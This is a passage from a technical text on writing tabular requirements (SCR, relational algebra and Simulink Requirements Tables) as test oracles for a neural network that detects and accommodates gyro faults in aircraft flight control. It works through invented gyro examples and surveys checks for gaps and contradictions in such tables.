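As printed, this condition needs two repairs. A member of R pairs some readings with actual values, while a member of Fᵢ consists of readings alone, so the intersection is empty however the gyro behaves. The comparison should use dom(R), the set of readings that occur in some pair in R. The exact region is also the wrong one. A healthy aircraft in gusty air produces readings outside it, and a faulty reading among those would look healthy. The paper's own explanation of its diagram uses the larger region. With both repairs the conditions are

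- detection of fault i: Fᵢ ∩ dom(R′) = ∅;
- identification of fault i: Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ = ∅ for every other fault j.

The invented pitch gyro from the previous section becomes suspect when its reading mQ differs from the prediction Est by more than 5 degrees per second, so dom(R′) contains the readings with |mQ − Est| ≤ 5. If the prediction always lies between −60 and 60, loss of power and loss of ground give readings of −90 and 90 that are at least 30 away from any prediction. These two faults therefore meet the condition for detection, but loss of signal does not.

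| Predicted pitch rate | Loss-of-signal readings that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 15 | none |
| 0 | −5 to 0 |
| −10 | −15 to −5 |
| −40 | none |

The condition for reporting a fault should apply to individual readings. The function must report fault i when the readings lie in Fᵢ and outside dom(R′), subject to whatever delay the requirement permits. A specification can't require the detection of every loss of signal, because an oracle that required a report at the moment of failure would reject a network that had used all the available information correctly. But overlap in a few readings doesn't justify dropping the detection requirement.

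Reducing the limit from 5 to 1 would shrink the overlap, but more gusts and modelling errors would then count as faults. The right value depends on how well the model predicts the aircraft's behaviour, which must be measured. Stengel argues in *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* that every failure-tolerant system needs some robustness. Here robustness means a wider dom(R′), which also lets more faults pass as healthy.

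Identification can also fail because the fault values of different gyros overlap. The three fault modes of a single gyro produce separate values, so its readings distinguish them. But if the roll and pitch gyros both report −8 degrees per second, either could have lost its signal. The condition fᵢ therefore has to include the other signals, for example by requiring that the pitch gyro's reading disagrees with its prediction while the roll and yaw readings agree with theirs.

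Even when the fault regions do not overlap, they may also leave gaps, so that no region covers the fault that has occurred. A gyro whose output drifts slowly away from the true value fits none of the three modes. Its readings eventually leave dom(R′), so the computer can detect a fault, but they may not enter any Fᵢ. Alexander and colleagues place such cases in the part of their diagram where identification is not feasible, although the formula for identification does not exclude them.

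*Distinguishing Sensor and System Faults by Utilizing Minimum Sensor Redundancy* (2017) points out that a faulty sensor and a fault in the system it monitors can show the same symptoms, and that diagnostic schemes generally assumed one of the two to be healthy. Tail damage, for instance, changes how the aircraft responds to the elevator, so a model of the undamaged aircraft would make a healthy gyro look faulty. The West Virginia exercise covers only sensor faults and excludes multiple, simultaneous and transient ones. Its authors call the partition incomplete.

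Later work includes such limits in the requirement itself. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues developed a logical language for specifying components that detect and identify faults in discrete event systems, in which behaviour is a sequence of separate events. An engineer can use it to state which alarm is required even when the observations are not always enough for a diagnosis. To apply it to an aircraft, the engineer would first have to reduce the aircraft's continuous motion to such events.

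### Flying on without the sensor

After a fault is identified, the fault-tolerance function can estimate the lost measurement and give the control law a complete set of validated measurements. Alternatively, it can bypass the control law and compute commands with another law that does not use the failed component. Alexander and colleagues associate the estimate with sensor faults and the new commands with actuator faults, though a sensor fault may also require a different law.

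The group defines success by the aircraft's motion, using two relations between the aircraft's state, the pilot's commands and the rates at which both change. One contains the high-priority requirements on how the aircraft responds to the pilot, which must hold even after a fault, and the other contains low-priority requirements, which need not.

Whether accommodation is possible therefore depends on the state of the aircraft, so the group divides the space of aircraft states instead of the space of readings. Some faults may be manageable in every state. With others, the aircraft cannot reach certain states without violating the safety requirements. For example, an estimated pitch rate might be accurate enough in cruise but not close to a stall. In the limiting case, accommodation is impossible in every state because no control law satisfies the requirements without the failed component.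 A better network would not help, because the limitation comes from the aircraft and its remaining equipment. The designers would have to add a sensor or relax the requirement.

### Why this material suits tables

The requirement is therefore divided into cases. The correct output depends on whether the readings fit the model and on which fault regions contain them, and it changes abruptly from one region to the next. A single formula for the whole space would hide those boundaries. The following table, constructed for illustration, covers the three gyros.

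| Do the readings fit the model, within its uncertainty? | Fault regions that contain the readings | Validated rates | Fault report |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | none | the three readings | none |
| yes | one or more | the three readings | none |
| no | exactly one | an estimate for the failed gyro, readings for the others | the gyro and its fault mode |
| no | two or more | undecided | undecided |
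| no | none | undecided | undecided |

A prose requirement might read, "If a gyro fails, the system shall identify it and substitute an estimate." That sentence covers only the middle row of the table. The table makes it easy to see which entries are undecided and why. The aircraft's engineers might decide that an unidentified fault should trigger a warning and a control law that uses no rate gyro. They might also find that no entry is safe, which would be a good reason to install a second gyro.

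The row for faults that still fit the model has the same entries as the fault-free row, but it is worth including because it records that the specifier accepts that a failed gyro will go unreported as long as its reading stays within 5 degrees per second of the prediction. The specifier accepts this because such a reading is still usable for the moment. A reviewer who disagrees can object to that specific row.

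The row for an identified fault can be expanded further. Three gyros with three fault modes each make nine combinations, and each combination needs its own response. If nobody has considered loss of ground in the yaw gyro, its cell stays empty. The table is less useful for finding a fault mode that nobody has thought of. Drift, for example, would have no cell among the nine. Only the table's final row would cover it, because that row is for readings that fit neither the model nor any listed fault. Every table of this kind should have such a row.

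The Naval Research Laboratory separated cases in a similar way in its own work on fault tolerance. *Model-based construction and verification of critical systems using composition and partial refinement* (Jeffords, Heitmeyer and colleagues, 2010) describes how to build a critical system in increments. Engineers specify normal behaviour as one component and fault handling as one or more others. They verify that the normal component has the properties required of the system. For each fault-handling component, they verify those properties again, typically in a weaker form, along with further properties about the faults. Proof rules then extend these results to the combined system.

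The weaker form serves the same purpose as the high-priority requirements in the F-16 exercise. In both approaches, the specifier must state which requirements still hold under a fault, and a controller that meets only those requirements in normal flight fails. The laboratory's method adds a proof that the normal and fault-handling parts still work when combined, and has been tried on a real avionics example.

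Dividing the readings into cases is easier than filling in the table entries. An SCR table normally gives one value for each case, but "an estimate for the failed gyro" can be any value close enough to the true rate. A relation can express that range directly.

### The military specification in relational algebra

Members of the West Virginia group worked with both notations. In *Experience in developing system requirements specification for a sensor failure detection* (1998), Del Gobbo, Napolitano and colleagues used SCR for a scheme that detects and identifies sensor failures. After the exercise of June 2000, the group's publications used relational algebra, in which a requirement is a set of permitted pairs and specifiers combine requirements with set operations.

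Let q be the true pitch rate and v the validated value. The requirement that v be accurate to within 2 degrees per second is the relation

A = {(q, v) | |v − q| ≤ 2}.

The requirement that v stay within the gyro's range is

B = {(q, v) | −90 ≤ v ≤ 90}.

A system that must satisfy both A and B must satisfy their intersection, A ∩ B. At a true rate of 10, the intersection permits any value from 8 to 12, and at 89 it permits values from 87 to 90. Each added requirement removes some pairs, so specifiers can write requirements one at a time and combine them later. Cases combine by union, with one relation for healthy readings, another for a failed pitch gyro, and so on.

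A table can present the same union with one row for each case, so relational algebra is compatible with a tabular layout. The group's choice of relational algebra shows that they wanted more freedom in the entries than SCR gave them. *An application of relational algebra* reports that relations were versatile for stating the requirements and gave a sound basis for computer-supported oracles. Cortellessa, Del Gobbo and colleagues later used a relational calculus to define fault-tolerance properties in general, in *Relational characterizations of system fault tolerance* (2005).

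The largest application is in *Formal specification of requirements for analytical redundancy-based fault-tolerant flight control systems* (Del Gobbo, 2000). It starts from MIL-F-9490D, the US Air Force's specification for flight control systems, and its supporting documents, which state the requirements informally. Del Gobbo rewrote the fault-tolerance requirements in relational algebra and applied the result to a De Havilland DHC-2, a general aviation aircraft, with standard autopilot functions. *Re-engineering fault tolerance requirements* (Del Gobbo and Mili, 2001) presents a specification from the same source that also includes the design constraints that follow from choosing analytical redundancy.

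Researchers who design a fault detection method often also choose the criteria for judging it, so the source of the requirements matters. A military specification exists before the method and takes no account of a particular algorithm's strengths. Del Gobbo found that the fault-tolerance requirements he derived from one, and the certification procedures that go with them, were considerably more demanding than those in the research literature. Good results by the usual research criteria would therefore not show that a neural network meets the Air Force's requirements. The comparison covers only one specification and one aircraft, and it does not include the practice of aircraft manufacturers.

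## Writing the tables for a neural network controller

Before writing any tables, Alexander and colleagues had to decide which outputs the tables would define. The fault-tolerance function takes sensor readings, actuator commands and the pilot's inputs. It produces validated measurements or commands, and a fault report. The group could specify these outputs directly, or draw the boundary around the whole flight control system and the aircraft and specify how the outputs affect the aircraft's motion.

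### The network's outputs or the aircraft's motion

Suppose the pitch gyro fails during a pull-up in which the true pitch rate is 3 degrees per second. One network estimates the rate at 2.8 and another at 3.3. The control law moves the elevator slightly differently for each estimate, but the aircraft follows the pilot's command both times. If the tables define the network's outputs, the writer must decide which estimates are acceptable. If the tables define the aircraft's response instead, both networks pass, and so does a third that bypasses the control law and computes its own elevator command.

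The group treated this as a choice between observability and abstraction. Specifying the outputs gives much more observability, the ability to see the exact values the network produces. The testers' control over the inputs is the same either way. The group chose abstraction because it wanted a specification that would fit many possible implementations and leave the designer some latitude.

A tester who checks the aircraft's response sees a network error only after it has passed through the control law, the actuators and the airframe. A brief wrong estimate may have no visible effect in one flight condition and a large effect in another. When the aircraft responds badly, the tester still has to find out whether the network or the control law caused it. The test also needs a simulator or an aircraft, whereas checking the network's outputs needs only a recording of its inputs and outputs.

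The paper partly mixes the two options. The fault report is an output of the network, yet it is among the quantities the tables define. For the flight parameters, the paper names the actual values as the specified outputs and then equates them with the validated values, which is correct only if every estimate is perfect. A table for cQ constrains the aircraft if cQ is the true pitch rate, but it constrains the network if cQ is the validated rate. The invented gyro tables above use the second meaning. A writer who needs both quantities should give them different names.

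### Three versions of each quantity

The group's variables fall into four families.

| Quantity | Monitored variable | Term | Controlled variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight parameter Y | mY | tY | cY |
| Actuator input U | mU | tU | cU |
| Pilot command MR | mMR | none | none |
| Fault report V | none | none | cV |

The flight parameters include altitude, speed, acceleration, angle of attack, gyro rates, and the deflections of the ailerons, elevators and rudder. For pitch rate, the new variable is tQ, which holds the value of cQ from the previous clock pulse. A term in SCR usually abbreviates a long expression, but here it is used as memory.

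The specification needs a memory because cY at a given moment depends on earlier values of mY. The computer takes time to process a reading, and the aircraft takes longer to react when a control surface moves. The same lag affects the requirement for accommodation. The group expresses manoeuvrability as a yes-or-no function of the pilot's commands and the actual flight parameters, each as a function of time. When the pilot pulls the stick, the pitch rate builds up gradually, so the table has to compare the present pitch rate with an earlier command. Comparing it with the current command would wrongly fail a healthy aircraft at the start of every manoeuvre.

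### Clock pulses in an event-driven notation

A flight computer tracks time only through its clock pulses. It processes a constant reading again at every pulse and misses any intermediate values a reading takes between pulses. In SCR tables, however, Heitmeyer and colleagues define an event as a change in the value of a variable, mode or term, so a constant reading causes no events. The real time between two steps of an executed specification may also differ from the time between two pulses.

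This matters because the laws of flight are differential equations. Suppose that a controlled variable satisfies

d(cX)/dt = F(t),

where F may depend on monitored and controlled variables, including cX itself. Let δt be the interval between two clock pulses. The change over one interval approximates the derivative:

(cX(t) − cX(t − δt)) / δt ≈ F(t).

If δt is also the unit of time, then δt = 1 and the formula becomes

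cX(t) = cX(t − δt) + F(t).

The new value is the old value plus F, the change during one pulse. Writers can easily overlook that F is measured per pulse, not per second. If an aircraft climbs at 10 metres per second and its computer runs at 50 pulses per second, F is 0.2 metres per pulse. Entering 10 would make the aircraft climb fifty times too fast.

To express the formula in tables, the group wanted SCR to carry out two assignments in sequence at each pulse:

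- tX := cX
- cX := tX + F

The first saves the old value and the second computes the new one. SCR provides no way to specify this sequence, because the dependencies between tables determine their order. The table for tX uses cX and the table for cX uses tX, so each would have to come before the other. The consistency checker described by Heitmeyer and colleagues reports such circular definitions as errors.

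SCR also lets a writer refer to a variable's previous value, but this can't replace tX, because "previous" in SCR means the state before the latest event. If three readings change between two pulses, there are three events in SCR, and the previous state is the one just before the third. For the flight computer, only one event has occurred, and the previous state is the one at the last pulse. The notation also differs, since the group's account uses a prime for the previous value and the earlier formulas use it for the new one.

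The effect shows up in the earlier relation for pitch rate, Q = dα/dt + a/V. Suppose the angle of attack α is rising at 6 degrees per second, or 0.12 degrees per pulse at 50 pulses per second, and a/V contributes another 2 degrees per second. The aircraft is then pitching at 8 degrees per second, and the gyro reports this correctly. When the new α arrives, the tables divide the change of 0.12 by 0.02 seconds, add 2 and obtain the correct estimate of 8. Then the accelerometer's reading changes slightly, but α has not changed in this step, so the computed dα/dt is zero and the estimate falls to 2. The residual is now 6, above the limit of 5, so the healthy gyro becomes suspect.

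The clock also exposes a case that the gyro's mode table doesn't decide. Suppose Gyro is Suspect, Count is 2, the gyro reads 9 and Est is 1. At the next pulse, the third in Suspect, the gyro reads 6, so Residual falls to 5. SCR has to process the new reading and the pulse one after the other, and the result depends on the order.

| Order of changes | Gyro | Count | cQ | cReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
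| reading, then pulse | Trusted | 2 | 6 | None |
| pulse, then reading | Failed | 3 | 1 | PitchGyro |

The aircraft behaves the same way in both cases, but the difference is permanent because no transition leads out of Failed. A network that is correct under one order would fail the test under the other.

A writer can settle the case by letting the mode change only at a pulse. The following replacement, also invented, assumes that whoever runs the tables always supplies the new readings before the pulse.

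| Old mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | @C(mPulse) WHEN Residual > 5 | Suspect |
| Suspect | @C(mPulse) WHEN Residual ≤ 5 | Trusted |
| Suspect | @C(mPulse) WHEN Residual > 5 AND Count = 2 | Failed |

The disputed case now leads to Trusted, and a reviewer can see that in the table. A disagreement that exists only while the readings are arriving no longer affects the mode. A residual of 8 at the start now leads to Suspect at the first pulse, whereas the original table left the gyro in Trusted.

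The same device handles the simplest form of the differential equation. An event table can set cX′ to cX + F at each pulse, because the cX on the right is the old value. The table for Count already does this with F = 1. An estimate that depends on the change in a reading since the last pulse, such as dα/dt, requires more stored terms, and their update order again needs care. The tables also don't include the rule that the pulse comes last, so only a reader who knows the rule can get the intended results from the specification.

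### One permitted value or several

In the table for three gyros, the entry for an identified fault is "an estimate for the failed gyro". A deterministic specification would replace this with a single value, such as Est computed by a stated formula. A non-deterministic specification would permit any value that meets a condition, such as being within 2 degrees per second of the true rate.

The deterministic version suits SCR, whose tables define functions, and it is usually simpler. However, it requires the specifiers to guess the exact function the network will compute. If the network's designers smooth the accelerometer signal and the specifiers do not, the two outputs will differ even though both may be good estimates. Avoiding such differences would require the two teams to coordinate closely. This would weaken verification, which depends on redundancy between two accounts of the same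 behaviour, because if both teams use the same wrong formula, their results will agree. Coordination would also restrict the designers early on, because they could no longer change any decision that affected the tables.

The non-deterministic version follows the traditional advice to state only the properties a system must have. It also lets the writer build a complicated requirement from several simple, loose ones. However, the SCR notation handles non-determinism awkwardly, which Alexander and colleagues call "the most striking limitation we have encountered".

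Heitmeyer and colleagues' checker treats non-determinism as an error. This is useful for a table meant to define a function, because two conflicting values for one case usually indicate a mistake. But they also hold that a requirements document should describe all acceptable implementations, and they define REQ, the required behaviour, as a relation. SCR's theory therefore allows a range of outputs that its tables cannot easily express.

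The group chose the non-deterministic version and later had doubts. A non-deterministic table fixes in the specification how far the network's output may vary, so the specifiers have to agree on tolerances with the verification team early. With a deterministic table, the verification team can decide during testing how far the network may deviate from the specified value, and can take special circumstances into account, but the specifiers have to agree on the design with the designers early.

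For a test oracle, agreeing on tolerances early seems better than setting them later. If testers set the margin at 2.5 degrees per second after seeing the network miss by 2.3, they learn nothing from the test. If they set it in advance, they can derive it from how much error the control law tolerates. The margin may still prove wrong, perhaps because nobody allowed for strong gusts. If it is a named constant, like the threshold Low in the reactor example, the team can revise it in one place and have a record of the change.

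SCR usually specifies ideal behaviour first and precision separately. This offers a compromise when there is one ideal value, as there is for the validated pitch rate, which should ideally equal the true pitch rate. It helps less when quite different actions are equally acceptable, such as when a network may either substitute an estimate or switch to another control law.

### The group's other complaints

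The usual SCR table computes one variable from others, but many requirements do not fit this form. Some relate only monitored variables and limit the situations the specification covers, for example by excluding simultaneous faults in two gyros. Others relate only controlled variables.

The group also disliked that tables can be combined only by making one depend on another's result, and found it "unsettling" that this dependency is not explicit. Explicit operators for combining tables would have let them impose an order on tX and cX. They also wanted operators that guarantee each new table makes the whole specification stricter, so that they could build it in steps until it was complete.

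Physical units were another problem, because the group had to represent angles, durations, engine speeds, positions, velocities and accelerations all as real numbers. They asked for a check that both sides of an equation have the same dimensions. This would catch an acceleration added to a speed, but might miss a confusion of radians with degrees, since both measure angles. In the relation for pitch rate, a/V is in radians per second, while the gyro reading is in degrees per second. Adding the raw numbers 1 and 0.035 in the earlier worked example would therefore give 1.035 instead of about 3 degrees per second. To catch this error, the check would need a record of each quantity's unit as well as its dimension.

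The group also complained that SCR leads writers to include more detail than a description of inputs and outputs would, because it describes behaviour through a model with internal states. The extra detail makes the specification more complex and can introduce inconsistencies. In the gyro example, the aircraft's engineers need a fault report when a disagreement lasts three pulses. The variable Count is there only because the notation needs a place to store the number of pulses.

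The group had hoped to finish modelling the system before expressing the model in SCR, but time pressure and the limits of the notation led them to mix the two activities. They therefore considered a program that would translate flight dynamics equations into SCR. Its rules would define how to represent time or approximate a derivative, so the specifiers could change such decisions late and apply them uniformly to every equation.

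The people who made these criticisms said they had very little experience with SCR, although Heitmeyer and Jeffords of the Naval Research Laboratory had helped them. They expected some of the difficulties to fade with practice and attributed others to legitimate trade-offs, such as the one between efficient execution and expressive power. Their specification was unfinished when they wrote the paper, so it provides evidence about how hard such tables are to write but no results from using them to judge a network.

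### Requirements Tables in Simulink

Engineers commonly design controllers in Simulink, a program from the company MathWorks in which they draw a system as connected blocks and simulate it. Since 2022 it has offered a block called the Requirements Table. Each row pairs a precondition with a postcondition that must hold whenever the precondition does. Menghi, Balai and colleagues, in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, give the notation a formal grammar. With e for a logical expression, it amounts to

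- t ::= c | v | prev(v) | t₁ ⊙ t₂
- e ::= t₁ ⊕ t₂ | ¬e | dur(e) ≥ c | e₁ ⊘ e₂
- row ::= e[d] ⇒ e
- table ::= row | row, table

The sign ::= means "has one of these forms", and the vertical bars separate the forms. A term t is a constant c, a variable v, the previous value of a variable, or two terms joined by an arithmetic operator ⊙. A logical expression compares two terms with an operator ⊕ such as < or =, negates another expression, requires an expression to have held for at least c seconds, or joins two expressions with ⊘, which stands for "and", "or" or "implies". The optional d in a row is how many seconds the precondition must have held before the postcondition applies.

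A table specifies requirements on traces. A trace is a sequence of records, each containing a time and the values of all inputs and outputs at that time. At record i, prev(v) is the value of v at record i − 1, or the initial value of v if i is the first record. A row holds at a record if its precondition is false or its postcondition is true. A trace satisfies the table if every row holds at every record.

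Menghi and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle whose input is the throttle th and whose output is the speed sp. They do not present the requirements as realistic.

| Row | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the throttle is positive | sp = prev(sp) + th |
| 2 | the speed was 160 at the previous record | the speed is now below 160 |
| 3 | the throttle is negative | the speed is lower than at the previous record |

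Row 1 has the form cX(t) = cX(t − δt) + F(t), which caused so much trouble in SCR. Row 2 is a flexible requirement because it permits any speed below 160. A rigid requirement gives only concrete values.

One of their traces has a record every 0.2 seconds. At 1.0 seconds the throttle is 2 and the speed has risen from 140 to 140.4. Row 1 requires 142, so the trace violates the table. The recorded increase of 0.4 is the throttle multiplied by the 0.2 seconds between records. Row 1 adds the whole throttle value at each step, so it implicitly uses one step as the unit of time, as the derivation for the aircraft did.

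Durations also depend on the interval between records. If the interval is fixed at Ts, a required duration c rounds up to a whole number of intervals, ⌈c/Ts⌉ · Ts. With records every 0.2 seconds, a condition required for 0.3 seconds must hold for 0.4 seconds, so it must be true at the present record and the two before it.

### The gyro in a Requirements Table

The gyro requirement can be rewritten in this notation, with an invented margin of 2 degrees per second around Est and a clock of 50 pulses per second. The outputs of the network under test are cQ and cReport.

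| Row | Precondition | Duration | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residual ≤ 5 and prev(cReport) = None | | mQ − 0.1 ≤ cQ ≤ mQ + 0.1 and cReport = None |
| 2 | Residual > 5 and prev(cReport) = None | | Est − 2 ≤ cQ ≤ Est + 2 |
| 3 | Residual > 5 | 0.06 s | cReport = PitchGyro |
| 4 | prev(cReport) = PitchGyro | | Est − 2 ≤ cQ ≤ Est + 2 and cReport = PitchGyro |

Row 2 requires the validated rate to lie within 2 degrees per second of the prediction if the reading disagrees with the prediction and the network has not yet reported a fault. Row 3 requires a report once the disagreement has lasted three intervals. The table no longer uses the variable Count. If Residual falls to 5 on the last pulse, the precondition of row 3 is false and row 1 applies, so the gyro remains in use.

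The table also permits the network to report a fault earlier than 0.06 seconds. A writer who wants to forbid that can add a row:

prev(cReport) = None and ¬(dur(Residual > 5) ≥ 0.06) ⇒ cReport = None.

Because all rows must hold together, a new row can rule out behaviour but never permit more. This provides the stepwise method that the West Virginia group had found missing from SCR. However, a row can also contradict the others and leave no acceptable behaviour.

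The table has to rely on the network's own earlier report to record a past fault, a weakness that the SCR version avoids. A network that falsely reports a fault violates row 1 at that pulse, but from the next pulse row 4 requires it to keep the false report. The tester sees one violation and then apparently correct behaviour. The SCR tables compute Gyro independently of the network, so a false report would disagree with the specification at every pulse. A Requirements Table can do the same if the block computes the mode as its own output.

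### Which complaints the newer notation answers

The treatment of time is the clearest improvement. According to MathWorks' *Specify Requirements Table Block Properties*, an engineer can make the block run at a fixed interval, and prev then refers to the previous time step, however many readings have changed since. However, MathWorks' *getPrevious, prev* permits the operator only in preconditions and in actions, which assign values to outputs. Row 1 of the vehicle table uses prev in its postcondition, which the documentation does not allow. An engineer who needs a previous value in a postcondition can first assign it to a variable in the action of an earlier row.

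The block also evaluates its rows in an explicit order, from top to bottom. MathWorks' *Leverage Evaluation Order of Formal Requirements* describes how a row can assign a value that later rows use. The group's two assignments become the action tX = prev(cX) and, in a lower row, cX = tX + F. If the writer reverses rows so that one uses a value before it is assigned, the simulation stops with an error.

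When two preconditions are true at the same step, the writer can choose what happens. MathWorks' *Specify Child Evaluation in Requirements Table Blocks* describes three settings. By default, the block evaluates all the rows independently. In the prioritized setting, it applies only the first row whose precondition is true. In the exclusive exhaustive setting, it reports an error unless exactly one row is active. A direct copy of the original gyro transitions would have two active rows when Residual falls to 5 on the third pulse. The prioritized setting would apply whichever of the two rows came first, and the exclusive exhaustive setting would report an error.

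The notation supports both sides of the group's dilemma about non-determinism. MathWorks' *Use a Requirements Table Block to Create Formal Requirements* describes two uses of the block. In the first, the block observes a model and issues a warning when a postcondition fails. A postcondition can be a range, written as [8,12] for all values from 8 to 12 inclusive, or as (8,12) to exclude the end points. In the second, deterministic use, the block generates its own outputs from actions, and separate blocks compare these with the model's outputs and stop the simulation if they differ. The example checks for exact equality, so an engineer testing a neural network would have to add a tolerance.

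The same page describes a separate tab for assumptions about the system's physical constraints, where the writer can put relations among monitored variables. A postcondition can relate several outputs, and the block checks it at every step if the row has no precondition. These features largely resolve the complaint about requirements that do not fit the pattern of one output per table.

Margins no longer have to be written into individual rows. MathWorks' *Define Data in Requirements Table Blocks* explains that a row can refer to a parameter whose value is stored elsewhere in the model or workspace. The verification team can then adjust a margin without editing the table. This addresses the group's practical concern, but someone still has to justify the margin and decide who may change it.

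Inputs and outputs can each have a physical unit, but the page does not mention a check that the two sides of an equation have matching units. Local data, which hold intermediate results, have no unit property. They also lose their values at the end of each time step, so they cannot replace SCR's modes or terms that persist.

Since 2024, a writer can also use MathWorks' *anyValue* keyword to leave an output unconstrained in a particular case. MathWorks intends it for cases outside the scope of the design. It would be a poor choice for the entries marked "undecided" in the table for three gyros. The aircraft still needs a safe response when the readings fit neither the model nor any known fault, and *anyValue* would accept any output from the network.

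## Checking the tables for gaps and contradictions

When engineers use tables as a test oracle, a mistake in the tables can lead to a wrong verdict on the network. If no row of a Requirements Table covers a case, any output passes, because a row holds whenever its precondition is false. If two rows require incompatible outputs for the same case, every network fails there. An SCR table with the same faults gives no value in the gap and two values in the overlap, so the verdict depends on the tool that runs it. Both faults are in the tables alone, so a computer can look for them before anyone trains a network.

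### Two formulas for each row

Take one row of a condition table, with the conditions c₁ to cₚ in its cells. Heitmeyer and colleagues require two things of it:

- coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₚ = true;
- disjointness: cⱼ ∧ cₖ = false for any two different cells j and k.

Coverage means that at least one of a row's conditions holds in every state, so joining them with ∨ ("or") gives a condition that is always true. Disjointness means that no two of them hold at once. A row that meets both requirements gives exactly one value in each state. Together, the rows must also include every mode in the mode class.

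The gyro example can show how a row fails. In the version of its mode table that changes mode only at a clock pulse, Gyro stays Trusted for a moment after the residual has passed 5. Suppose a writer wants the validated rate to switch to the prediction at once, and puts the residual into the condition table:

| Mode of Gyro | Condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Residual < 5 | Residual > 5 |
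| Suspect, Failed | False | True |
| cQ = | mQ | Est |

The row for Suspect and Failed passes both checks, since False ∨ True is true and False ∧ True is false. The row for Trusted satisfies disjointness but not coverage. If the gyro reads 6 and the prediction is 1, the residual is exactly 5, both conditions are false and cQ has no value. This gap is easy to miss because "below 5" and "above 5" seem to cover the whole range. A residual of exactly 5 is plausible because SCR's basic model treats a pitch rate as a whole number of small steps. Changing < to ≤ closes the gap, but also changing > to ≥ would make the conditions overlap at 5, where cQ would have to be both 6 and 1.

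In event tables and mode transition tables, only disjointness applies. Suppose the writer of the pulse-based mode table forgets part of the last row:

| Old mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | @C(mPulse) WHEN Residual ≤ 5 | Trusted |
| Suspect | @C(mPulse) WHEN Count = 2 | Failed |

The conjunction of the two events is

mPulse′ ≠ mPulse ∧ Residual ≤ 5 ∧ Count = 2.

This is true at the third pulse if the gyro agrees with the prediction again, and Gyro would then have to become both Trusted and Failed. The One Input Assumption prevented the corresponding rows of the original table from applying at the same time, but it does not prevent that here because the same pulse triggers both rows.

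An overlap can also arise through a term. Aguirre, Frias and colleagues give SCR tables for a simple autopilot in *Describing and Analyzing Behaviours over Tabular Specifications using (Dyn)Alloy*. In one of its modes, the autopilot waits until the aircraft is no more than 1,200 feet below the altitude the pilot has selected, and then switches to the altitude mode. If the pilot selects a new altitude in the meantime, it returns to a basic attitude mode instead. But the new selection can bring the difference under 1,200 feet, which could trigger both transitions at once. The table avoids this with an extra condition, that the selected altitude has not just changed.

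Events have no equivalent of the coverage check because a variable keeps its old value when an event is not in its table, so neither formula detects a forgotten event. For example, the original gyro table passes the disjointness check even though a gyro that starts with a residual of 8 stays in Trusted for as long as that residual persists. Another of Heitmeyer and colleagues' checks catches a few such omissions. It requires some chain of rows to lead from the initial mode to every other mode, so it would detect the omission of the only row that leads to Failed, but not the omission of a row from Suspect back to Trusted.

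### What the checks found after human review

The consistency checker in the SCR toolset tests a row by deciding whether the formula for that row is true in every case. If it is not, the tool displays the faulty part of the table with a counterexample. Heitmeyer and colleagues ran the checker on a revised requirements document for the A-7 flight program. A team of the laboratory's computer scientists and a team of engineers who maintained the program for the Navy had already reviewed that document.

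In 36 condition tables with 98 rows, the checker reported 19 errors. Two were false alarms, reported because the tool had too little information about combined settings of two input devices. The researchers confirmed by hand that those rows were correct. The other 17 were real errors, all missing cases. Nine of them arose because the tables left out one of the three values the variable Slewing can take. Three more came from a change in the document from three steering phases to four, after which nobody had updated all the tables.

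The researchers plausibly explain why reviewers had caught the overlaps in these tables but not the gaps. A reader can find an overlap from the table alone, but finding a gap also requires knowing every value that a variable can take, which the A-7 document gave elsewhere or not at all. Reviewers could miss gaps in the gyro tables for the same reason. If somebody adds a fourth mode, each table with rows for only the old three will have a gap, even though the table itself hasn't changed.

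The three mode transition tables were much larger, with 48 modes and 700 rows. The checker found 57 violations of disjointness in them, 54 of which were in the table for the weapons modes. In one of the other three, the same event at latitudes between 70 and 80 degrees could take the navigation system from its inertial mode to either of two modes. Heitmeyer and colleagues concede that a few of the 57 are probably not errors, since some of the events may be impossible. Many of the ambiguities in the weapons table were already in the prose documents it was based on.

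The whole analysis took only 245 seconds on a workstation of the time because the formulas are small. The checker examines each row separately for coverage and compares entries two at a time for disjointness. The mode transition tables had 4,319 pairs to compare, more than half of them trivial. Checking such formulas can take exponentially long in the worst case, but the A-7 tables were far from that case. Reviewers made the same checks by hand when certifying the Darlington nuclear plant. That certification cost over 40 million dollars, which also covered comparing the requirements with the code. Parnas complained that the simple checks distracted the reviewers from the difficult questions of safety.

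Rockwell Aviation had a similar experience in 1998 with the specification of a flight guidance system. According to Heitmeyer, the SCR tools exposed 28 errors, many of them serious, in a document that the project leader said "represented our best effort at producing a correct specification manually". Entering the specification into the toolset exposed about a third of the errors, before any analysis. The consistency checker found another third, and the simulator found the rest. The errors found by the simulator matter most for an oracle because they were in tables that had already passed the checks for gaps and contradictions.

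### Simulation and safety properties

The simulator runs the tables on a scenario, a sequence of changes in monitored variables, and shows the resulting values. Users can build a mock control panel so that a pilot can try out the specified behaviour without reading a table. They can also enter properties they believe to be true, and the simulator reports any scenario that violates one. A property of the gyro tables might be that cQ equals Est whenever the fault report names the pitch gyro.

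Scenarios cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the toolset also translates the tables for SPIN, a model checker that explores the reachable states of a finite version of the specification. The number of states grows so quickly with the number of variables that this often fails on a full specification. For a US weapons system with over 250 variables, the laboratory first removed detail from the model, and SPIN then found a serious safety violation. Theorem provers avoid enumerating states. The laboratory applied two of them, TAME and Salsa, to a cryptographic device with eight required security properties. Each proved seven automatically and flagged a possible violation of the eighth, which the simulator confirmed. Some of the proofs needed auxiliary facts about the reachable states, which another tool generated from the tables.

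Aguirre and colleagues translate the autopilot's tables into Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all cases up to a chosen size, often billions, for counterexamples. If it finds none, a larger counterexample may still exist.

### Tables with ranges and memory

The gyro's Requirements Table is harder to check than an SCR table because it is flexible (it permits ranges of outputs) and stateful (it refers to previous values). MathWorks' *Analyze Requirements Table Blocks for Requirements Specification Problems* describes Simulink's own analysis, which finds incomplete and inconsistent requirements and rows that use a value before another row has assigned it. By default, the analysis treats the inputs as independent, so it can report problems that cannot physically occur unless the engineer states the physical limits as assumptions or includes the rest of the model. It does not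 support flexible requirements that use persistent variables. Menghi and colleagues built Theano for tables that are both flexible and stateful.

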